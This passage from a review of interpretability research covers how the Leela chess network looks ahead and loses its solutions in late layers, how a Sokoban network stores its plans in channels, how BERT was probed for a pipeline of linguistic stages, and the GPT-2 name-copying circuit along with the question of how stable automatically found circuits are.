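Together these experiments are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves in such positions. They are weaker evidence about how it looks ahead. A network that had learned a pattern like "a sacrifice here allows a rook to give mate there" would also need information about h4, and might pass many of the same tests. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of the algorithm. Their results are also weaker when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the other 4,095 entries of head 12 does more damage than zeroing the single one.

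### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) follows up on this difference by sorting puzzles according to the squares their moves land on. In a 112 puzzle, such as the knight sacrifice, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

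Head 12 in layer 12 matters most in type 112 puzzles, where patching it lowers the log odds by 0.73. In type 111 puzzles, two heads in layer 11 seem more important, and in types 122 and 123, patching any one head has little effect. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. The clearest part of Jenner's mechanism therefore seems to apply mainly to sacrifices, and the network may use other mechanisms for other tactics.

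Cruz also found effects further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square did the most damage when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square (11223), and very little when the fourth and fifth did (11233). The third and seventh moves follow a similar pattern, which suggests that the network reuses some mechanisms for moves at different distances. Probes predicted the seventh move's square more accurately on this network than on a random one, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

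Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares several. Cruz studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles and reports that corrupting the squares that matter to one line often makes the network choose the other. This switch would be expected if the network considers both lines, but two competing patterns could produce a similar one.

### Reading a move from every layer

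Sandmann and colleagues wanted to know which move Leela would choose if it stopped early. In a transformer, each attention or feed-forward part adds its output to a running total. To read a move after layer 8, for example, they set the outputs of all later parts to zero and passed the total for all 64 squares to the ordinary policy output. Leela also rescales the total after every addition, and they kept the later rescalings so that the result would be in roughly the form the policy output normally receives. This method extends the logit lens and needs no extra training.

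A tournament between the readouts, each always choosing its top move, tested whether these early choices were meaningful. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Readout | Rating |
|---|---|
| input, before any layer | 351 |
| layer 0 | 609 |
| layer 5 | 993 |
| layer 10 | 1,082 |
| layer 12 | 1,356 |
| layer 13 | 1,670 |
| full network | 2,268 |

Deeper readouts play better, so they evidently contain information about chess. Through the middle of the network, however, the ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, while the typical spread of the probabilities hardly changes. This suggests that the early layers don't simply hold a weaker version of the final answer.

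In one puzzle that the network solves, the correct first move is a knight sacrifice on g3. This move first ranks highest in layer 6, with a probability of 27 per cent. A losing queen check ranks above it in layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move ranks highest in layer 12, with 52 per cent. The sacrifice returns to first place in layer 13 and ends with 88 per cent.

### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

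Sandmann and colleagues filtered the Lichess collection much as Jenner's team had, but selected puzzles where the right first move ranked first in some earlier layer and not in the final output. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

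In the paper's main example, the player can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Stockfish rates every other move as losing by the equivalent of more than four pawns.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen takes f1, check | 45.7% | 53.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| queen takes h2, check | 23.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
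| queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

The network plays the retreat to c8 and loses. This is fairly typical of the set. A sacrifice is part of the solution in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaces the right move with a quiet one. In 63.4 per cent, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step can have displaced it.

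Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's three main tests to check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square again had an outsized effect. Removing the single entry in head 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In the example, it cut the probability of the winning capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. The network still represents the third move, and this information still supports the right move, though less strongly.

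### Steering away from safe moves

The quiet replacements suggested that the late layers favour safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured this with Stockfish 8's evaluation formula, which McGrath's team had used on AlphaZero. They calculated how much each legal move would change the score for a concept such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighted by a layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 70 per cent probability to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 30 per cent to one that removes 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

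They did this for 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games. The early and middle layers favored moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

Next they tried to reverse the preference by changing the activations h of every square in one layer:

h′ = h + αLv.

Here v is the direction that most increases the full network's preference for a concept, averaged over ordinary positions and scaled to length 1. L is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. The best setting acted on layer 13 and made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats.

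On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. Sandmann and colleagues chose the setting on these puzzles alone, then applied it to the forgotten puzzles. After they removed the 53 that appeared in both sets, it recovered 71.7 per cent of the rest. Random directions, tuned in the same way, helped much less.

### Whether the late layers override a solution

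Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the right move and that learned "safety priors" then override it. The network might instead have learned the quiet moves from the search it was trained to match, so they ran that search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the right move. The network's quiet moves are therefore mistakes even by its own training score. These positions were probably not in its training data, so a bias towards safe moves that usually works could have carried over to them.

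It is less certain whether the right move was ever a "solution". In the main example, it already had the highest probability after layer 0, where four queen captures shared 98 per cent of the probability. A crude preference for captures would explain this without any look-ahead. With a readout at every layer, some will also rank the right move first by luck.

Removing the look-ahead entry gives a better estimate of how often the lead depends on calculation. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had found look-ahead and the right move still led in layer 13. When they removed the entry in head 12, the right move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they removed the head's other 4,095 entries. Removing a similar entry in another head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the information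 could take other routes. But for more than half of the puzzles, nobody has shown that look-ahead put the right move in the lead, even though the sample included only puzzles where look-ahead had been found.

The readouts have limits too. Setting all later parts to zero puts the network in a state that it never enters in normal play, as an input of zero did in Primozic's adder. Each readout is also only a running total, so a move that leads partway through the network can lose in the end without later parts having overturned a decision.

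Layer 13 ranks the right move first in only 76.7 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves, so the final layer corrects the choice in about 5,500 of them. The final layer also demotes the right move in 3,781 forgotten puzzles where layer 13 ranked it first. In the other forgotten puzzles, more than half of the set, the right move had already lost first place by layer 13, although the last attention step briefly restored it in some.

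The steering result also needs care, because the added vector may push the network towards captures, checks and sacrifices in general. One of these is the right first move in 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, so such a push would help even if no layer had found the solution. The vector is also large, at half the length of a typical activation. The same setting solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which supports this explanation. It recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in that set, but the higher rate may only mean that the never-solved puzzles are harder.

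Sandmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Concepts that separated these moves more sharply also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. However, three of the four safety concepts steered better than expected from this relationship, and reducing opponent threats was the largest outlier.

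They also steered the network towards aggression in layer 2, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the right move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the final layer. This is some of the best evidence for their account, because steering that mainly helped earlier layers find the move should have raised its probability sooner.

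I think the late shift towards safe play is well established for this network, and it clearly makes the network miss some winning moves. The stronger claim, that look-ahead had found the solution and a separate safety mechanism overrode it, probably holds for a substantial share of the puzzles but has not been shown for most of them. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran the causal tests on only one network and did not identify which parts implement the preference for safe play.

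### Influence and decision

Probes show that the network can represent a future move, and patching and ablation show that this can affect its choice, but even in solved puzzles it can do so without deciding the choice. Sandmann and colleagues report a median probability of 79.5 per cent for the right move in their solved set. A fall of 1.5 in the log odds would lower that to about 46 per cent, which could easily still be the highest probability of any move. Jenner's ablations therefore show that look-ahead contributes to the right choice, but not how often the network would choose differently without it.

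In the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent before the first move, but 75.6 per cent once the right move has been played. The low first estimate may mean that the network never found the win. But the value output uses the same final activations as the policy, so a late change may instead have masked the move in both outputs.

In the complete engine, the external search usually determines the move instead. It tries the sacrifice and reaches the position beyond it, which has the higher value. With the search limited to 2,048 positions, Leela plays the right first move in 99.1 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

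## Planning in a network trained to solve Sokoban

Leela's policy learns to imitate a search, and nobody has precisely described how its network looks ahead. Analysts better understand planning in a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, although that network was trained without search. They have identified where it stores a plan and many of the weights that build one.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes and four targets in a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

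*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on Sokoban by trial and error. The networks received neither a model of the rules nor a planning module. Later analysts mostly studied a copy trained with slightly different rewards: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. Solving a four-box level in 30 steps without taking a box off a target earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points.

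The network has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers forms a map across the board called a channel, so there are 96 channels. A layer updates a square's numbers using the 3 × 3 block around it, with the same weights everywhere, and also receives a rough summary of the whole board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The channels carry over to the next move, so a plan could develop over several moves.

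### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should benefit from more time to think. They made trained networks do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised the share of solved medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A simpler recurrent network, without maps of the board, did not improve.

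Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the copy of the network that later work examined. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they report a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points from six extra steps. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives that copy's results at each difficulty.

| Levels | Solved without extra steps | Solved with six extra steps |
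|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. On levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them. The network also gains time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that the circles serve the same purpose as the extra time.

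### Reading and redirecting the plan

Extra time could help even a network that doesn't plan, for instance one that slowly applies many rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the plan itself in a network of the same design that they had trained separately.

Researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that the event would never happen. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, and did far better than a probe that read the board directly. When the network had to wait for five steps, which gave it 15 ticks of computation, the probes' predictions became more accurate over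 those 15 ticks.

Next they tried to change the network's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations at the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. They counted the edit as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.

Editing the player's route worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30 per cent for random probes. The success rate for editing a box's route ranged from 56 per cent in the first layer to 81 per cent in the third, where the rate for random probes was 4 per cent. The stored directions therefore influence what the network does, often over many moves.

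Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence is weakest for evaluation, where it consists largely of examples in which the decoded plan first takes an impossible route and then changes, or in which two boxes swap targets. They inferred from similar examples that the network searches by extending paths from boxes and targets at the same time, but they did not trace the weights that would carry out this search.

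Their edits were also easier to make on hand-built levels than on ordinary ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues tested box directions on hard levels in 2024, they could impose a chosen direction 49 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a test as successful if they could impose any of the alternative directions. On this looser measure, they succeeded only 21 per cent of the time with the player's directions, probably because the player's route mostly follows from the plan for the boxes.

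### Channels and kernels

In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could find the plan without probes because individual channels stored it. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by what each appeared to represent.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| future moves of the player in one direction | 10 |
| paths in several directions | 29 |
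| the next move | 8 |
| positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| no label | 21 |

In a "right" channel for boxes, a strong value (negative in some channels) on a square means the player will push a box right from there. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover up to about fifty. Having both lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. The second box's direction stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term one.

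The 3 × 3 sets of weights between channels, called kernels, extend these paths. A box pushed right moves one square to the right, so a forward kernel raises "right" on that square. A backward kernel raises "right" on the square to the left, because a box pushed right from there would land on the current square. Weaker kernels add turns. The weights that take the board as input start paths at both boxes and targets, and the paths grow towards each other.

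Leaving out some terms, the new value of a channel at one square is

h = o × tanh(μ + i × j),

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are weighted sums over the surrounding squares, each squashed into a fixed range. At a wall, o can become strongly negative, which makes h negative too. The same kernels that extend a path then carry the negative value back along it and erase its last steps. The formula is only an approximation, because it treats an older part of the network's memory as constant, and doing that in the real network lowered performance by about 21 per cent.

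When several directions are active on one square, the short-term channels inhibit each other until only the strongest stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good paths. Normally one path soon suppressed the other, but after they set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, both stayed active.

### A blocked path on a small grid

A made-up example shows how these parts can work together. The player starts at a2, the box at b2, and the target is c5.

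| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 2 | player | box | floor | floor | wall |
| 3 | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | wall | wall | floor | wall | wall |
| 5 | wall | wall | target | wall | wall |

The example uses only "right" and "down", and its arithmetic is much simpler than the network's. The box's path starts at b2 with a value of 1 for "right". The target's path starts at c4 with a value of 1 for "down", because pushing the box down from there puts it on the target. Both paths grow by one square per tick and keep 90 per cent of their value, and the target's path stops when it meets the box's path. A wall has a value of −2. Ninety per cent of any negative value passes back one square per tick and is added to the value there.

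| Tick | b2 right | c2 right | d2 right | c2 down | c3 down | c4 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | | | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

At tick 3 the two paths meet at c2, where "right" has a value of 0.90 and "down" has 0.81, so the plan continues right towards d2. At tick 4 the wall at e2 adds −1.8 to d2. At tick 5 d2 passes −0.89 back to c2, which reduces "right" to 0.01, so the plan switches to "down". No negative value remains at c2 to pass on to b2, so the first push stays in the plan, which is now to push right once and then down three times. The player can carry it out by pushing right, walking round through b1 to c1 and pushing down.

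Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backwards from the target went past the correct turn, hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. Negative values then spread back from the second wall, the other branch replaced the blocked one, and the path joined the one from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept a plan that went through that wall.

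They repeated this test on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 49 per cent for short-term ones. Negative values in short-term channels also come from the competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

### Tests of the wider account

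If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate more than erasing the memory of the other channels. To test this, the researchers replaced the values in chosen channels with ones computed only from the previous view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the rate by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

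Directly editing the box channels changed the network's next move as intended in 86 per cent of cases, slightly more than with the earlier probes. Edits to the next-move channels worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels feed almost directly into the output, so this result provides little evidence about planning.

The account also explains why the network can solve zigzag levels of up to 15 × 15 squares but not 16 × 16. Path values fade as a plan grows longer, and training on small boards did not require values that last over long plans. The network runs on these larger grids with a small probe in place of its usual output layer. Multiplying the weights that update the channels by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. This is a good test because it used the proposed mechanism to repair behaviour outside the training levels. A factor of 1.4 was too high for one 40 × 40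 level, where the plan got stuck in a loop.

### Comparison with a textbook search

A textbook search needs a representation of each possible state, a transition model that gives the result of each move, a rule for choosing what to explore, and a value function for choosing between plans. The extension kernels partly act as a transition model, since they mark the square where a push would take a box, and walls count against impossible moves. Path strengths work somewhat like values, because they determine which path survives. The network also grows paths from both ends, which resembles bidirectional search.

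The network extends a separate path for each box, with the plan spread over many squares and layers, rather than building a complete board for each possible future. Its values also do not reflect the penalty for each step. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the long one. When they left the long path three squares short instead, it chose the short one. The network normally prefers short paths only because they connect sooner.

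In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to explore. The later study found something like a value in the strength of each path, which a probe looking for a single total could easily miss. The lack of correlation is still evidence against a close match with A*.

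The 2025 paper's first title referred to "a transition model and value function", but the published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), describes what the network does as planning. "Planning" suits the evidence better, because the network stores future moves, revises them and acts on them, but only partly resembles a search algorithm. The published version still makes the bolder claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The network certainly builds plans that lead to targets, but the evidence that its values differ from the training reward comes largely from the two-path level, with a starting state that the researchers set by hand.

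### The parts without labels

Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and some labels are imprecise. A weighted sum of board features and future moves had an average correlation of only 0.66 with the box channels and 0.48 with the combined-path channels. The sum cannot capture rejected paths or gradual changes, so these figures may understate how well the labels fit. The kernels look regular when averaged, but most of the individual kernels that extend "down" do not show the ideal pattern.

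The basic design seems to recur across training runs. An automatic method found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and most of those networks showed the competition between directions. But all the networks had the same architecture, which uses maps of the board and so makes it natural to store a plan square by square.

Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another and back, which it sometimes does to shorten the player's walk. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

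## Grammar, names and rhymes in language models

Sokoban has few rules, so the researchers knew roughly what a plan would have to contain. Predicting which subtasks a network needs to continue English text is much harder, but researchers have started from definite expectations about how language models handle grammar, names and rhymes.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with text that people wrote. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token the writer used. For example, after "The best pet is a", a model might give "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "cat" 0.3. The loss is then 0.69 if the writer chose "dog" and 1.20 if the writer chose "cat". The performance criterion is the average of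 this loss over a very large amount of text. It rewards the model for imitating that text one token at a time and has no separate terms for verbs or rhymes.

A program could score fairly well by counting how often each word follows the few words before it. Researchers have found more sophisticated mechanisms than this inside language models, so Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the sceptical view that the models do little more than such counting on a huge scale. On that view, the models would approximate Block's machine with its stored conversations.

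### The classical pipeline in BERT

Many older programs analysed a sentence in fixed steps, from word classes through syntax to meaning. For "Mary gave John a drink because he was thirsty", the steps would look like this.

| Step | Example of a result |
|---|---|
| word classes | "gave" is a verb |
| constituents | "a drink" is a noun phrase |
| dependencies | "drink" is the object of "gave" |
| entities | "Mary" is a person |
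| semantic roles | Mary gives and John receives |
| coreference | "he" is John |

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same order in BERT, a transformer from Google. BERT is trained to predict hidden words in a text and scored on its predictions, and it can use the words on both sides of each hidden word. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes on eight labelling tasks, including the six in the table. Each probe received only the activations for the words it had to label, such as "he" and "John", so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

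Information can be spread over several layers, so they gave the first probe only layer 0 (the words without any context), the next probe layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 24 layers. If adding layer ℓ raises the score on a task by Δ(ℓ), then

expected layer = [1 × Δ(1) + 2 × Δ(2) + … + 24 × Δ(24)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(24)].

They also trained a probe that could use all the layers at once, and recorded how much weight it learned to give each one. Word classes came earliest on both measures, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Entity labels fitted this order less well, because many were already correct after layer 1.

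Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. After identifying it as the thing smoked, they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT follows the classical order on average but can revise an early decision based on a later one.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the average order statistically. The expected layers correlated very strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.93), but the average position of the learned weights did not (r = 0.32, which could easily be chance). For all eight tasks, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of them it came in the first. The gains were more evenly spread for the tasks concerned with meaning.

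The expected layer confuses how deep most of the progress happens with how far the rest spreads across later layers. Suppose layer 1 adds 6 points to the probe's score on each of two invented tasks. On the first task, layer 2 adds another 2 points and later layers add nothing, so the expected layer is (6 + 4)/8 = 1.25. On the second, layers 12 and 24 add 1 point each, so the expected layer is (6 + 12 + 24)/8 = 5.25. BERT would make most of its progress on both tasks in layer 1, but a few hard examples would make the second look four layers deeper. Niu and colleagues call the claim of a pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They think the data fit equally well with a network that handles all levels of language in parallel throughout its layers.

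Niu and colleagues also built a probe that can choose different layers for different sentences, and ran it on ten other tasks with 20 random starts each. Tasks about surface features of the text, such as sentence length, favoured lower layers. Without those tasks, the rank correlation between layer and linguistic level fell from 0.50 to 0.13. But the "semantic" tasks include identifying the verb's tense and whether the subject is plural, which are arguably grammar, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer who said so. Some of the failure to separate syntax from meaning may therefore come from how the tasks were labelled.

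The differences between random starts of the probe are more worrying. BERT was the same network in every run, yet on the task of spotting two swapped words, one run of the probe often favoured the last layer and another did not. The choice of layer therefore depends partly on the probe, and also on the examples, since a probe without any context already gets 89 per cent of word classes right. The words the probe relied on varied much less between runs and made linguistic sense, for example nearly always the verb for tense.

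Even a stable order of layers would be weak evidence of processing stages. A stage produces something that the next stage uses, but one probe can succeed at an earlier layer than another without any such connection. In the Toronto example, the new role may have caused the new entity label, or both may have followed from the word "playoffs". To find out, someone would have to change the role in BERT's activations and see whether the entity label changed too. Neither study did this, although Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this limit of probing.

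*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and left a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. Researchers had to intervene on a language model to find out what it does with that information.

### Following a name through GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) intervened on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They tested it on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which most readers would complete with "Mary". They chose this task partly because a simple rule solves it: pick the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

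On 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to being about 35 times as probable. Its probability averaged only 49 per cent, because many other words can follow "to". (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of only about 80 per cent, perhaps because it required the name to beat every other word as well.)

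Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the output. They prepared versions of each sentence with three unrelated names, so that there was no right answer. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output on the original sentence with its output on the altered one, but let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the model's output or one later head. This method, which they call path patching, separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They first found the heads that put "Mary" into the output, then the heads that influence those, and so on back to the start. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

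| Group | Heads | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous-token | 2 | "went" | record that the word before is "John" |
| duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | find the first "John" and pass on its position |
| induction | 4 | second "John" | find "went", after the first "John", and pass on the position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | collect this information and steer the name movers away from "John" |
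| name mover | 3 | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | help to supply the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for subject. Without the signal from these heads, little would steer the name movers toward one name over the other, because they copy almost any name they attend to. In a separate test, the name came out among the top five words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

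The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John", or only the place where it first occurs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had other names, or the same names in a different order. The difference between the two names' logits came out close to

2.31P + 0.99T,

where P is 1 if the information about position is right and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the wrong one. Position therefore counts more than twice as much as the name. If both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so GPT-2 then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Adding more words at the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the heads pass on a distance between the two "Johns" instead of an absolute position.

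One group of heads in the circuit, the induction heads, was already known for continuing repeated sequences. After "John went … John", such a head would raise the probability of "went". In this circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", though Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

The steps in the table also differ slightly from the rule that made the task attractive. The circuit picks the name that occurs only once, while the rule is to pick the name that isn't the subject. The two agree on every sentence in the original set. Wang and colleagues separated them by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. "Mary" is still the right answer, but both names now occur twice. GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 per cent of these cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure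 was 0.4 per cent. A network that had found the subject of the last clause would not be misled so easily. The researchers concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence, because the description of the circuit predicts which repetition causes the errors.

### Heads that oppose the answer and heads that step in

The negative name movers attend to "Mary" like the name movers, but they lower its score. A person planning how to do this task would not have included them. Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the loss when the model is wrong. Suppose the obvious name is correct nine times out of ten. A model that gives it a probability of 0.99, and gives 0.01 to the word that follows in the tenth case, has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61, or about 0.47. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss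 is about 0.33. Because the loss penalizes overconfidence, a part that lowers the score of the right answer can still improve the model's average performance.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers to check that they had found every one. The difference between the logits fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied the name, and the researchers added the eight with the largest direct effects to the circuit. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to "John". The negative name movers also became less negative, and one of them began to support the right answer.

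The cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest it may be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, because a network trained this way would perform better if it had substitutes for the missing parts. They did not test this.

Backups make ablation results hard to interpret. Someone who removed only the name movers would conclude that they hardly matter, although path patching shows that they supply much of the answer in the intact network. Someone who removed only the backups might conclude the same about them. Ablation reveals the job the two groups share only if both are removed at once, and an analyst who does not know about the groups has no obvious way to pick them out of the about 67 million possible subsets of 26 heads.

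### How faithful and how stable

Wang and colleagues tested their account by replacing every attention head outside the circuit with its average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They used averages because setting heads to zero gave noisy results. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original difference between the logits.

That sounds good, but a cut-down circuit without the backups and the negative name movers did about as well. The test cannot tell which of the two circuits is the better description. They therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the full network, and compares what is left:

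incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|,

where F is the average difference between the logits. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should be close to zero for every K. It was small when they chose K at random or removed a whole group. The cut-down circuit failed these easier versions. But when they searched for the worst K, adding one head at a time, the incompleteness of the full circuit reached 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The cut-down circuit did similarly badly. The heads in these sets came from several groups and formed no pattern that anyone could interpret, so there are evidently interactions that the seven groups do not capture.

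The circuit also includes only attention heads. Each layer of GPT-2 has a feed-forward part too, and Wang and colleagues left all of these running. Removing any single one after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the network unable to do the task. The 26 heads are a good account of how the names move around, but they cannot complete the sentence by themselves.

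Since 2022, researchers have written programs that search for circuits automatically, and they often test these programs on the name task. The results are not very stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the circuit a program finds. They cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, in which paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits markedly, and earlier work by Miller and colleagues, in which measures of faithfulness depended on details of the test procedure.

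Their remedy is a vote. They delete examples at random, run the search on what remains, and repeat this many times. A connection counts as in the circuit if the search includes it in more than a share τ of the runs, and as out if the search excludes it that often. Otherwise they leave it undecided. If p is the probability of deleting each example, then with high confidence none of the settled decisions will change after up to

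r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

changes to the set of examples, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, r is 5. On GPT-2's language tasks, the circuits that survived the vote had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than the ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

The instability concerns automatic searches, so it doesn't settle whether the circuit in the table is correct. Wang and colleagues found that circuit by hand, with many follow-up experiments on single heads. The guarantee also covers changes to only a handful of examples, which is far less than paraphrasing all of them. If a search makes the same mistake on every sample, the vote will keep that mistake. The vote does remove connections that appeared only because of which sentences happened to be chosen, and there seem to have been many of those.

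### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

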